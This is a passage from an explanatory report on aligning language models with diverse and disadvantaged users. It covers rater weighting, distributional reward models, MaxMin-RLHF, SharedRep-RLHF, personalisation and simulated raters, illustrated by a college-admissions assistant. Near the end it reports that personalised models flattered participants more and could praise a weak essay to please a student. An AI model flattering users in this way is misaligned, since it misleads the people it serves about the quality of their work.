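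*PLURAL* builds preference data from a survey that has already reached people whom AI developers rarely recruit. The Integrated Values Survey covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, with nationally representative samples. The researchers drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing.

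For each person and each group of survey questions, a language model wrote requests that the person might make to an AI system. It then wrote two answers to each request, one that fitted the person's survey responses and one that opposed them. A second step expanded the answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply. The researchers report about 500,000 of these records, covering 20 countries: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil, Canada, China, Czechia, Germany, Iceland, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Malaysia, New Zealand, North Macedonia, Portugal, Russia, Sweden, the United States, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

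A representative survey reaches more people in hardship, but its answers can reflect constraints just as raters' choices do. In one record based on the survey, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against it, partly because losing the job would threaten the family's income. The survey offers fixed choices, so the language model supplied the reason about income. The respondent may have opposed unofficial strikes on principle or been unable to risk a week's pay.

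The researchers used PLURAL to train separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay equal or merit-based bonuses, and GPT-5 Mini placed the answers on nine cultural scales. The target was each country's position in GLOBE, an earlier study of culture. Training on PLURAL reduced the average distance from the target by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India).

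Training on Community Alignment brought a moderate improvement in India and almost none in Brazil, although it supplied about 54,000 Indian records, compared with PLURAL's 18,000. People then compared answers from the two sets of models without knowing which was which. In India, they judged the PLURAL model's answer more typical of national values 62% of the time. In Brazil, the figure was 52%, indistinguishable from chance.

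These tests provide little evidence about poorer people, since GLOBE surveyed middle managers and most of the Indian evaluators were men under 30. Training also reduced the differences between countries. The five trained models differed from one another only 18% as much as the five GLOBE profiles did. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers, instead of learning from pairs of answers, raised this to 30%.

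### Weighting raters to match a population

Developers who already have preference data can count some raters' choices more than others'. They first need to choose a target population. Liu and colleagues consider choosing what to estimate a more basic problem than fitting a richer model.

Suppose that 20% of the college assistant's raters are low-income, as before, but that 40% of the students it serves are. The weight for each group is:

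weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the raters

If 20% of raters have low incomes but developers want that group to have 40% of the influence, each low-income rater gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each of the others gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. When developers fit the reward model, they multiply the penalty for each comparison by the weight of the rater who made it. If some raters complete more comparisons than others, developers should also divide each rater's weight by the number they completed. Otherwise a rater who does 100 comparisons counts ten times as much as one in the same group who does ten.

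After weighting, essay tips win 60% of the comparisons instead of 80%. The reward model still scores them higher than the grant information, by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 instead of 1.39, even though the grant information would do more good on average. Weighting corrects each group's share of the data, but it doesn't account for how much each person has at stake.

A developer could reverse the ranking by giving low-income raters a weight above 2.5 and reducing the other raters' weights to match. The developer would then be judging that low-income students' needs should count for more, rather than correcting the sample.

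Weighting also works only if the low-income raters who took part choose as other low-income students would. If all of them had laptops and free evenings, a weight of 2 would double the influence of students like them but still give none to low-income students who apply by phone between shifts.

### When a few raters carry large weights

Large weights make results depend on a few people. Survey statisticians estimate the cost with a formula associated with Leslie Kish:

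effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The result is the number of equally weighted raters who would give about as precise an estimate. With 200 low-income raters at a weight of 2 and 800 others at 0.75, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,250 = 800. The table shows what happens when fewer of the 1,000 raters are low-income but their target share stays at 40%.

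| Low-income raters out of 1,000 | Weight of each | Weight of each other rater | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.75 | 800 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.63 | 279 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.61 | 120 |

In the last row, one low-income rater counts as much as 33 others, so a single person who misreads the question can noticeably change the result. On a question that divides people evenly, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 9.

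Developers can limit the noise by capping the weights, but this brings back some of the original bias. If they capped the weight of each of the 20 low-income raters at 5, the effective sample size would rise from 120 to 565, but those raters' share of the total weight would fall from 40% to 14%. Recruiting more low-income raters avoids this trade-off, though it costs more.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared weighting with training on a smaller, more representative panel. They chose the panel by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. The lottery had quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, based on the US population. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 of PRISM's participants.

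One Llama model learned from the panel's choices alone. A second learned from the choices of all 1,394 usable participants, with each person weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery, and a third learned from everyone's choices without these weights. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. Compared with the unweighted model, the panel model won 62% of the time and the weighted model won only 52% of the time.

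The panel's advantage is hard to explain, because Sana and colleagues prove that weighting gives the same training objective as averaging over every panel the lottery could draw. They trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The panel model also saw each of its records about ten times as often, but the models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened its training.

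Matching a population's demographics doesn't guarantee that a panel shares its circumstances. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US participants. The others had the right mix of ages and education levels for an American panel, but most had probably never dealt with American rents or medical bills. The panel had no quota for income. Each quota applied to only one characteristic, so a panel could include the right number of women and the right number of unemployed people but no unemployed women.

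### When each group asks its own questions

Weighting can't help when a group has given no judgements of a certain kind. Suppose low-income students ask the college assistant only about financial aid, and high-income students ask only about essays. Low-income students, many of them reading on phones, prefer short answers, while high-income students prefer long ones. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour short answers about aid and long answers about essays. A low-income student who then asked about an essay would get a long answer, and reweighting the existing records couldn't reveal the mistake.

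Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this problem with tools from the study of cause and effect. Confounding occurs when something about users affects both what they ask and which answers they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and also like more technical answers. If developers know which group each user belongs to, they can adjust for confounding, but only if the groups overlap. For every combination of request and answers, overlap requires:

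0 < P(seeing this combination, given the user's group) < 1

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that it is enough for each group to see every combination of the features that affect choices, such as topic and length, rather than every possible text. For example, low-income students need to judge some short and some long answers about essays, but not every essay question.

They tested the effect of overlap with Siththaranjan and colleagues' relabelled version of Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which includes helpfulness and harmlessness judgements for both ordinary and harmful requests. This let them vary how often a simulated user's aim matched the type of request. At a 50% match, aim and request type were unrelated. At 100%, users who cared about helpfulness judged only ordinary requests, and users who cared about harmlessness judged only harmful ones.

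Each of the three reward models was trained on 30,000 comparisons and received the user's aim along with the text. The basic model treated the aim as another input. The two-headed model processed the text in a shared part, then scored it with a separate part for each aim. The adversarial model added a penalty whenever the user's aim could be guessed from the shared part, which encouraged the model to ignore clues about who was asking. The table shows how often each model predicted the right choice when users judged the type of request that did not match their aim.

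| Match between aim and request type in training | Basic model | Two-headed model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no overlap, all three models did little better than guessing. The more elaborate designs helped only once the training data included some mismatched cases. Making 20% of cases mismatched gave the adversarial model about three-quarters of the accuracy gain that a complete mix would have given. Its accuracy on matched cases fell only from 68.4% to 67.9%.

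A developer could create cases where users' requests don't match their aims by assigning some requests at random. If users always wrote requests that matched their aims, assigning 40% of requests at random between the two types would make 20% of cases mismatched, because half of the random assignments would match anyway. This is harder in practice than in the experiment because there are many more than two types of request and developers seldom know users' aims or incomes.

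Features of the answers can be correlated in the same way. If the cheapest college in every set of answers is also the closest to home, a reward model can't learn whether a student cares about cost or distance. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers that varied in truthfulness and in how well they followed instructions, then tested them on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two qualities had been unrelated in training, but 57.8% when they had nearly always gone together.

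Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning requests at random across a representative group of people and showing them pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. They also suggest asking raters for reasons, though Wu's experiment with swapped answers shows that people sometimes justify a choice they didn't make. Random assignment also has a drawback, because a high-income student who judges an answer about grants has to imagine needing one. As a compromise, Community Alignment has people judge a shared set of requests before writing their own.

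### Decisions for whoever collects the data

The choice of target population can determine whether a group counts. Community Alignment's target was generative AI users in each country, while Sana and colleagues aimed to match all US adults. If the college assistant's developer chose current customers as the target, weighting would leave low-income students at their 20% share. Choosing all college applicants would give more influence to students who don't use the product, including those who never tried it and those who left because it didn't help them.

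Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool of raters, which includes people from many groups, from a representative one, which roughly matches the population. A developer can have some of both. If a group makes up 2% of the target population, a proportional sample of 1,000 raters includes only 20 people from it. Recruiting 200 instead and giving each a weight of 0.1 provides ten times as much information about the group while keeping its overall influence at 2%. The effective sample size for the whole population falls only from 1,000 to about 830. The larger sample would also help developers train a separate reward model for the group.

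To weight preference data by income, developers need to ask participants about their income and know how income is distributed in the target population. It therefore makes sense to copy the wording of questions from a census or a national student survey. For example, a question about whether someone could pay an unexpected bill is more useful if a statistics agency has already asked it.

These records need protection. Community Alignment told participants not to include names, addresses or other identifying details in their requests. A data company could also withhold raters' answers about income and pass on only the weights. But with just two groups, a weight of 2 would reveal that a rater was low-income. Weights based on several characteristics would reveal less.

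Pay affects who takes part and how carefully they work. The company that recruited Community Alignment's raters paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, so people could earn different amounts for the same work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that, even at these rates, education was the hardest characteristic to balance. Among the US raters, 42% had at least started a graduate degree, while 8% had gone no further than secondary school. Many people over 55 also struggled with the software and needed help by video call, which a developer would have to budget for.

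Language was another barrier. Community Alignment's raters compared answers in five languages, but they had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English so that the company could check their work. This excluded people who speak no English, and it probably made less educated people harder to recruit in Brazil, France, India and Italy. Translating the instructions and hiring checkers for each language would let them take part. Language also affected the answers of some of the 21 models, which were more traditional and survival-oriented in Hindi than in English.

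## Which training objectives protect people whom the majority outvotes?

A developer can recruit more low-income raters and show them answers about financial aid, but if most raters still have high incomes, they will outvote the low-income raters. How well the assistant then serves low-income students depends on the training objective, the quantity that training maximizes.

Suppose the college assistant can also give a mixed answer, with most of the essay tips and a short explanation of the Pell Grant. In the table, each group's favourite answer scores 1 and its least favourite scores 0.

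| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average | Lowest group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Grant information | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mixed answer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.7 |

Training for the highest average score leads the assistant to give the tips. A max-min objective, which makes the worst-served group's score as high as possible, leads it to give the mixed answer. If the assistant knew which group each student belonged to, it could give tips to one group and information about grants to the other, and everyone would score 1.

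### Predicting a range of scores

A developer who knows nothing about the raters can still find out which answers divide them. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, predicts how an answer's score varies from rater to rater instead of giving it a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean score, m, and a standard deviation, s, and the scores follow a bell curve. The predicted chance of a choice is then

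P(A chosen over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Developers fit the means and standard deviations by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, as in ordinary training. The other version divides the scale into fixed steps and estimates what percentage of raters would put the answer on each step.

The version with steps suits the Pell Grant example because it can give tips a score of 1 for 80% of students and 0 for the rest. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has no gap between those scores, and it predicts that tips will beat the mixed answer 58% of the time instead of the true 80%.

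Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the predictions to measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's range)

A value near 1 means that raters mostly agree about each answer. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the bell-curve version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness choices, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices, and 0.53 for the two combined. The low combined value showed that something was dividing the choices, even though the model had no information about which instructions each rater had followed.

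Training can then aim for a low point in each answer's range of scores instead of the mean. When Siththaranjan and colleagues compared answers by their mean scores, the version with steps ranked the harmful answer higher in 32% of pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When they used the 1st percentile, the figure fell to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for a standard reward model.

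A low percentile can protect low-income students too. The 10th percentile is 0 for tips, 0 for grant information and 0.7 for the mixed answer, so the mixed answer wins. But if low-income students were only 5% of raters, the 10th percentile for tips would be 1, and tips would win. The percentile has to be lower than the protected group's percentage of raters.

This caution can also hurt a minority. Grant information is useless to 80% of students, so its 10th-percentile score is low even though the other 20% badly need it. Without the mixed answer, grant information would do no better than tips.

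A wide range also doesn't show who dislikes an answer, or why. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% and 44% of cases. Format and unclear requests were also common causes. A system that avoids disputed answers might therefore end up protecting people who dislike long replies.

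Flagging disputes is still useful because standard reward models' scores barely reflect them. Zhang and colleagues found that these models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Models that predicted a distribution of scores were 16 percentage points more likely to rank a disputed pair as more disputed than an agreed one. A developer could then look at the flagged pairs and ask raters about their circumstances.

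### Raising the lowest group's score

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose giving each group its own reward model and training the language model to maximise

(lowest average score in any group) − β × (drift from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the usual penalty for drifting.

Developers may not know which group a rater belongs to, so the method can sort raters by their choices. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that gives their combined choices the highest probability. It then refits each model to its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Suppose a student chose tips over both grant information and the mixed answer. If one reward model gives each choice a 90% chance and another gives each a 20% chance, the probability of both choices is 81% under the first model and 4% under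 the second, so the student joins the first model's group.

The language model then writes answers, each group's reward model scores them, and the next update raises the score of whichever group scores lowest. In the Pell Grant example, the mixed answer scores only 0.7 for high-income students, so the next update makes the assistant sometimes give tips instead. Ignoring the drift penalty, training settles when the assistant gives tips one time in eleven and the mixed answer otherwise, with both groups averaging 0.73.

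Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews with GPT-2, a small early language model. They simulated a majority of 80% who wanted positive text and a minority of 20% who wanted short text. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min objective produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so a single review could satisfy both groups. It is harder to satisfy both students who want tips and students who want grant information, because the two compete for space in the same answer.

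The second test used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with OpenAI's GPT-4 simulating the raters. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, according to each group's preferences. By the minority's preferences, the max-min models won 56% to 60% of comparisons across three pairs of groups. Standard models trained on ten majority raters for each minority rater won 45% or 46%, but the max-min models seem to have learned from equal numbers of raters from each group. Standard models trained on equal numbers won 52% to 54%, so the fairer estimate of the gain from max-min training is 2 to 8 percentage points. With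 only about 50 test requests, a gain of that size could be due to chance.

Sorting raters into groups also requires enough data from each rater. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater isn't enough for objectives that favour broad approval, because it doesn't show whether raters are indifferent or evenly split. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under certain assumptions. Someone must still decide how many groups to look for, and the groups will reflect whatever divides raters most. Developers might end up with one group that likes long answers and another that likes short ones, with low-income students in both.

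*MPO* (2025) proposes an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF that uses fewer resources. The paper describes MaxMin-RLHF as resource-intensive, because it needs several reward models, and says that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

### When a tiny group decides for everyone

Max-min does not depend on the size of the worst-served group. When an assistant switches from tips to the mixed answer, each high-income student loses 0.3 and each low-income student gains 0.8. If 20% of students are low-income, the losses average 0.24 across all students and the gains average 0.16. If only 1% are, the losses average 0.297 and the gains 0.008, a ratio of 37 to 1, but max-min still rules out an assistant that only gives tips. Low-income students would have to make up more than 27% of the total for training for the average to favor the mixed answer over tips.

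*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states the trade-off in general terms. Suppose a change makes everyone in the majority better off by Δ and everyone in a badly served minority worse off by Δ. If the minority is a fraction ε of the population, the average rises by (1 − 2ε)Δ. Training for the average therefore favors the change whenever ε is below one half, while max-min rules it out however small ε is.

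Whether that is a fault depends on what the minority stands to lose. Many people would accept slightly worse essay advice for everyone so that a few students learn how to pay for college, but far fewer would let one rater who hates bullet points remove them from everybody's answers. A developer who uses max-min has to decide before training which groups deserve this protection.

Nash welfare, which Halpern and colleagues discuss, is a compromise between adding people's scores and taking the lowest, because it multiplies them. Suppose tips are worth 0.1 to low-income students instead of 0. With a 20% minority, the product for tips is 1^0.8 × 0.1^0.2, or 0.63, and the product for the mixed answer is 0.7^0.8 × 0.8^0.2, or 0.72, so the mixed answer wins. With a 1% minority, the products are 0.98 and 0.70, so tips win. Very low scores count heavily, but their effect also depends on how many people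 have them. However, if tips were worth exactly 0 to anyone, the product for tips would be 0, and that person would have a veto again.

A group's score can also hide the people who are worst off within it. Suppose a quarter of the low-income students can't receive the grant because of their immigration status. An answer that covers only the grant might score 0.75 for low-income students as a group without helping these students at all. Developers could make them a separate group, but the more finely they divide raters, the less data they have about each group.

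### Learning about a small group from everyone

A reward model for a small group has few choices to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review test with different minority shares and found that MaxMin-RLHF gave the two groups roughly equal results only when the minority reached about 20%. With fewer minority raters, the method relied on a poor model of the preferences it was meant to protect.

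Their solution assumes that groups care about many of the same things in different proportions. All the raters' choices train a shared part of the reward model, which picks out a small number of traits. Each group's choices then determine only how much weight that group gives to each trait:

score for group u = (features of the answer) · B · w(u)

The table of numbers B converts the answer's features into traits, and w(u) lists the group's weights, which add up to 1. High-income and low-income students both want accurate deadlines and clear explanations, so the model can learn to recognise these from everyone's choices. The few low-income raters need to teach it only how much more they care about cost. The language model then trains on the max-min objective as before, with an extra penalty where the score estimates are uncertain.

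In one experiment, a small language model answered school maths problems. The simulated majority wanted short answers, the minority wanted long ones that worked through the reasoning, and both groups gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score under each method. A model trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.415.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
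|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Mukherjee and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% in win rate, which comes from the test with a 5% minority. Against the model trained on the true scores, SharedRep-RLHF won 25% of comparisons and MaxMin-RLHF won 5%, a difference of 20 percentage points. SharedRep-RLHF still lost three-quarters of its comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. A shortage of data can't explain that, so some of the gap between the two methods may be due to unstable training.

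When the minority's share was 15% or 20%, it did better under MaxMin-RLHF than under SharedRep-RLHF, probably because a group with enough data is better off with its own reward model than with a mixture of traits learned mostly from other people. In the film review test, where both groups wanted short text, SharedRep-RLHF did better at every share. With a 1% minority, it raised the minority's score from 0.59 to 0.69, out of a possible 0.81.

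The researchers built a shared preference into both experiments and labeled each rater's group in the data they gave the method. If hardship leads people to want something that better-off raters never consider, the shared traits may not include it.

### Is one group's gain equal to another's?

Scoring each group's favourite answer as 1 makes the groups look comparable, but it assumes that the best answer is worth as much to a high-income student as to a low-income one. In the earlier example, low-income students gained 10 from grant information and high-income students gained 1 from tips. Rescaling both gains to 1 removes that difference.

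Some such choice is unavoidable because comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note. The choice hardly matters with a single reward model, but with two, adding 1 to all of one group's scores can change which group has the lowest score. The table shows three ways of setting the scores, assuming that the assistant can vary its answers and ignoring the drift penalty.

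| How developers set the scores | Answer with the highest average | What max-min produces |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups from 0 to 1 | Tips | Mixed answer 91% of the time, tips 9% |
| Low-income students' scores multiplied by 10 | Mixed answer | Tips 88% of the time, mixed answer 12% |
| Both groups from 0 to 1, then 1 added for high-income students | Tips | Grant information every time |

Every student ranks the three answers in the same order in all three rows, so rankings alone can't show which row is right.

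In the middle row, recognising low-income students' greater need makes max-min serve them worse, because the scores measure what people gain from an answer. High-income students can never gain more than 1, so they usually have the lowest score, and training focuses on raising that score. In the last row, the extra point stands for advantages that high-income students have whatever the assistant tells them. Low-income students are now the worst off with almost any answer, so training gives them what they want most. A developer who chooses max-min to help disadvantaged people therefore needs scores that reflect how people's lives are going overall, which no comparison of two answers can provide.

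Under Mukherjee and colleagues' rule, the worst-served group is the one whose scores would leave a model's answers most varied if developers trained it on those scores alone. This is often the group with the mildest preferences. But adding 1 to all of a group's scores can change whether it is worst served without changing how varied the model's answers would be. The rule can therefore hold only if the groups' scores are already comparable.

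One defence of rescaling is that it stops a group from gaining influence just because its scores are spread more widely. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) builds a similar idea into the training algorithm, which measures each answer against the scores of its own preference group. This keeps a minority's signal from disappearing among the majority's, but the algorithm still treats a step up on one group's scale as equivalent to a step up on another's.

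### A separate score for each user

When groups can receive different answers, they don't compete over a single one, so there is less need to compare their gains. Brodkey and colleagues use this in a method that compares each group's result with the best that a single policy could do for that group. Their algorithm looks for an assistant that, within every group, wins at least about as many comparisons as it loses against any fixed alternative.

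Their method also allows groups to overlap. A student can be low-income, live in the countryside and be the first in the family to attend college. Ten yes-or-no characteristics like these produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to train a separate model for each. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one model on all ten groups at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If that group is a tenth as large, protecting it takes about ten times as much data. The guarantee applies to each group's average, and it is strongest when members want the same thing. If group membership doesn't predict what people prefer, knowing it doesn't improve the worst case.

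Other methods fit a score to each person. The one that Kirk and colleagues tested in PRISM-X, called P-DPO, adapts direct preference optimisation. It gives each user a list of numbers built from a set of components that all users share:

user's list = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + …

Training learns the components from everyone and the weights, w, from the individual's own choices. The list goes into the language model ahead of the user's request and takes up as much room as ten words or word fragments. For every recorded choice, training combines two penalties:

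α × (penalty using the person's own list) + (1 − α) × (penalty using a generic list)

A user who has never rated an answer gets the generic list, so their model is shaped by everyone's choices and again follows the majority's preferences.

In PRISM-X, participants at first slightly preferred the individually fitted model to the one trained on pooled choices. After full conversations, they rated the individually fitted model 1.5 points higher out of 100, and there was no significant difference in how often each model came first. Participants said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the individually fitted model than for the standard one, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, though they did not actually pay.

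Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through their requests. If mostly low-income students ask about aid, a model can learn what such students like without knowing who they are. Both models got some of their advantage from longer answers. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the individually fitted model kept a significant lead over the standard one, while the pooled model's lead shrank much more. PRISM recorded no incomes, so the study can't show whether individual fitting helps people in hardship more than others.

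People may also prefer a model that isn't more useful to them. Both trained models flattered participants more than the standard model did, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and acted more like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits. A model that learned each person's weaknesses could make this worse, for example by praising a weak college essay because the student enjoys praise.

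### Simulated people are a poor substitute

Most research on these methods relies on simulated raters, as the MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF experiments did. Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulation works by having GPT-4o simulate each of their participants, using the profile that person had written.

When GPT-4o simulated the participants, its overall ranking of the four models was close to theirs. The order was the same when GPT-4o held its own conversations with the models, but the top two swapped places when it only read the real participants' conversations. It was much worse at predicting what a particular person would choose. When it read a participant's conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the person's own ratings. When it held the conversations itself, it picked the favourite 32% of the time.

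The order in which models were listed also heavily influenced GPT-4o. When it held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model listed as the best 45% of the time and the last 7% of the time, while real participants chose each position 23% to 29% of the time. The simulated people talked about work–life balance and universal basic income, while the real ones were more likely to raise abortion or immigration. The simulated people also resembled one another much more than real people did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing.

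Simulations can show that an algorithm recovers preferences that researchers defined in advance, such as a liking for short reviews. They provide little evidence that MaxMin-RLHF or SharedRep-RLHF would serve real low-income people better, because the simulated differences between people may not match the real ones.

### What deployed systems use, and what they would need to know

Of these four methods, only personalisation appears in public accounts of deployed AI products, usually in a simpler form than P-DPO. According to Kirk and colleagues, companies typically take information about the user from their settings or a memory of earlier conversations and add it to the model's instructions. The model stays the same for everyone. The written descriptions in PRISM-X worked similarly and did worse than no personalisation. However, the study used small open models, and Kirk and colleagues expect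 the approach to work better with leading models.

The published tests of distributional preference learning, MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF all use research models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that personalisation and MaxMin-RLHF make it more explicit how developers combine preferences, but that some of this work has not become settled practice. Companies disclose so little about their training that some may use these methods without saying so.

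An assistant that adapts to people's circumstances has to know them or guess, and guesses that are accurate overall can still often be wrong about the minority. Suppose the college assistant guesses income correctly for 90% of all students, but for 97.5% of high-income students and 60% of low-income students. Low-income students would then average 0.6, less than the 0.8 they would get if everyone received the mixed answer.

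A careful assistant would use the mixed answer when it was unsure whether a student was low-income. If q is the chance that the student is low-income, tips have an expected score of 1 − q, grant information q, and the mixed answer 0.7 + 0.1q. The mixed answer is best when q is between 27% and 78%. But this calculation uses the rescaled scores. If low-income students gain ten times as much, tips are best only when q is below about 4%.

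Even a correct guess about someone's circumstances could hold them back. An assistant that knows a student has little money might suggest only cheap colleges nearby. A college with higher tuition might have cost the student less after generous aid, but the student's choice, and so the training data, would not reflect that. The student would pick one of the nearby colleges, and the assistant would record this constraint as a preference for staying close to home. It might keep acting on that preference after the student's finances improved.

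PRISM-X did not test for this effect. It found that 92% of participants still agreed with the descriptions of their ideal AI that they had written two years earlier, but those descriptions were about how an AI should behave. A person can want honest and polite answers both before and after losing a job or paying off a debt.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their comfort with personalisation at an average of 74 when it was based on what they had stated or rated themselves, and 53 when it was based on what a system inferred from sources such as their demographics, chat history or psychological traits. The college assistant could follow that preference by asking whether a student would like to hear about financial aid, so that the student wouldn't have to disclose their income and the assistant wouldn't have to guess it.

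## Can training aim at what people would want on reflection?

The methods so far learn from choices people have actually made. When the stallholder picks business advice over an evening course, no training objective can recover what she would have chosen if her village had let girls attend school. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to follow people's considered judgements instead. A system could try to predict those judgements, or developers could give people the time and help to reach them.

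### Predicting a wiser self

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A and his volition is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a future superintelligent AI should act on humanity's shared volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together.

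Some of these predictions go much further than others. If the stallholder wrongly thinks that no employer values a certificate, telling her the facts might quickly change her mind. Predicting what she would want after years of education is a bigger step, and she might not recognise the result as her own view. Yudkowsky thinks people who help a friend should stop at the small steps, and accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. A superintelligence could look further ahead, but Yudkowsky would give distant future selves more power to forbid things than to demand them.

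Yudkowsky's method of combining people's volitions would count the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. A rule like this could help the low-income students who need grant information. But Yudkowsky gives no formula for comparing the strength of people's wishes, and in the same essay he doubts whether the rule belongs in the AI's starting design.

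The AI would need either a complete readout of each person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. Programmers would write the first method for working out what people would want, and the AI would use it to work out which method people would prefer. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting methods might lead to different final answers. The AI could conclude that the stallholder would want a bigger stall if the method starts from her at thirty, but a degree if it starts from her at eleven.

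*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal for AI to discover, and holds that people have the particular morality of their own culture. Yudkowsky allowed for a similar possibility and wanted the AI to stop safely if people's volitions proved too chaotic to predict, but the stallholder would then get no advice.

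Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, brings the idea closer to ordinary machine learning. Someone may prefer cat videos but wish they preferred maths videos, and Hoang calls this wish a volition. Volition learning would predict what people would prefer if they were better informed and had thought more deeply. It would use data on both what people do and what they say they want. Hoang suggests assuming that what people say they want is closer to their volitions, so that a system could learn from how this differs from what they do.

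The assumption is plausible for the Moral Machine players who saved high-status characters in the game but asked for equal treatment on the slider. It fails for the tenant who takes $50 today while saying they would rather wait for $60. The rent explains why the tenant's choice differs from their stated wish, and an assistant that followed the wish would leave them $5 short. The stallholder's words and choices agree, so there is no gap to learn from. Predictions about a better self are also hard to check, because nobody can ask that self whether they are right. Hoang doesn't specify who decides what makes a self better, so in practice the system's designers would decide.

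### Setting a floor under people's preferences

In their position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people already say they want accurate and honest AI, but reward answers that agree with them. They propose that AI systems should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Advice that meets these standards can vary with people's values, such as how much weight they give to family or independence. Kazeev and Phan don't try to predict what people would want on reflection.

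Developers would judge the floor mainly by evidence other than raters' approval:

- For accuracy, they would use forecasting scores and check whether events the model calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.
- For competence, they would measure results chosen in advance, such as whether a business plan led to a working business.
- For honesty, they would compare the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities.
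- For lawfulness, they would look to measures of how predictably and evenly a society applies its rules, and the model would refuse to help with bribery or fabricated evidence.

Kazeev and Phan base the floor on goals that AI laboratories already accept, and expect existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes to enforce it. Developers would publish each version with their reasons, and affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge it. The right to challenge is weaker than a vote, and people working long hours would probably use it least.

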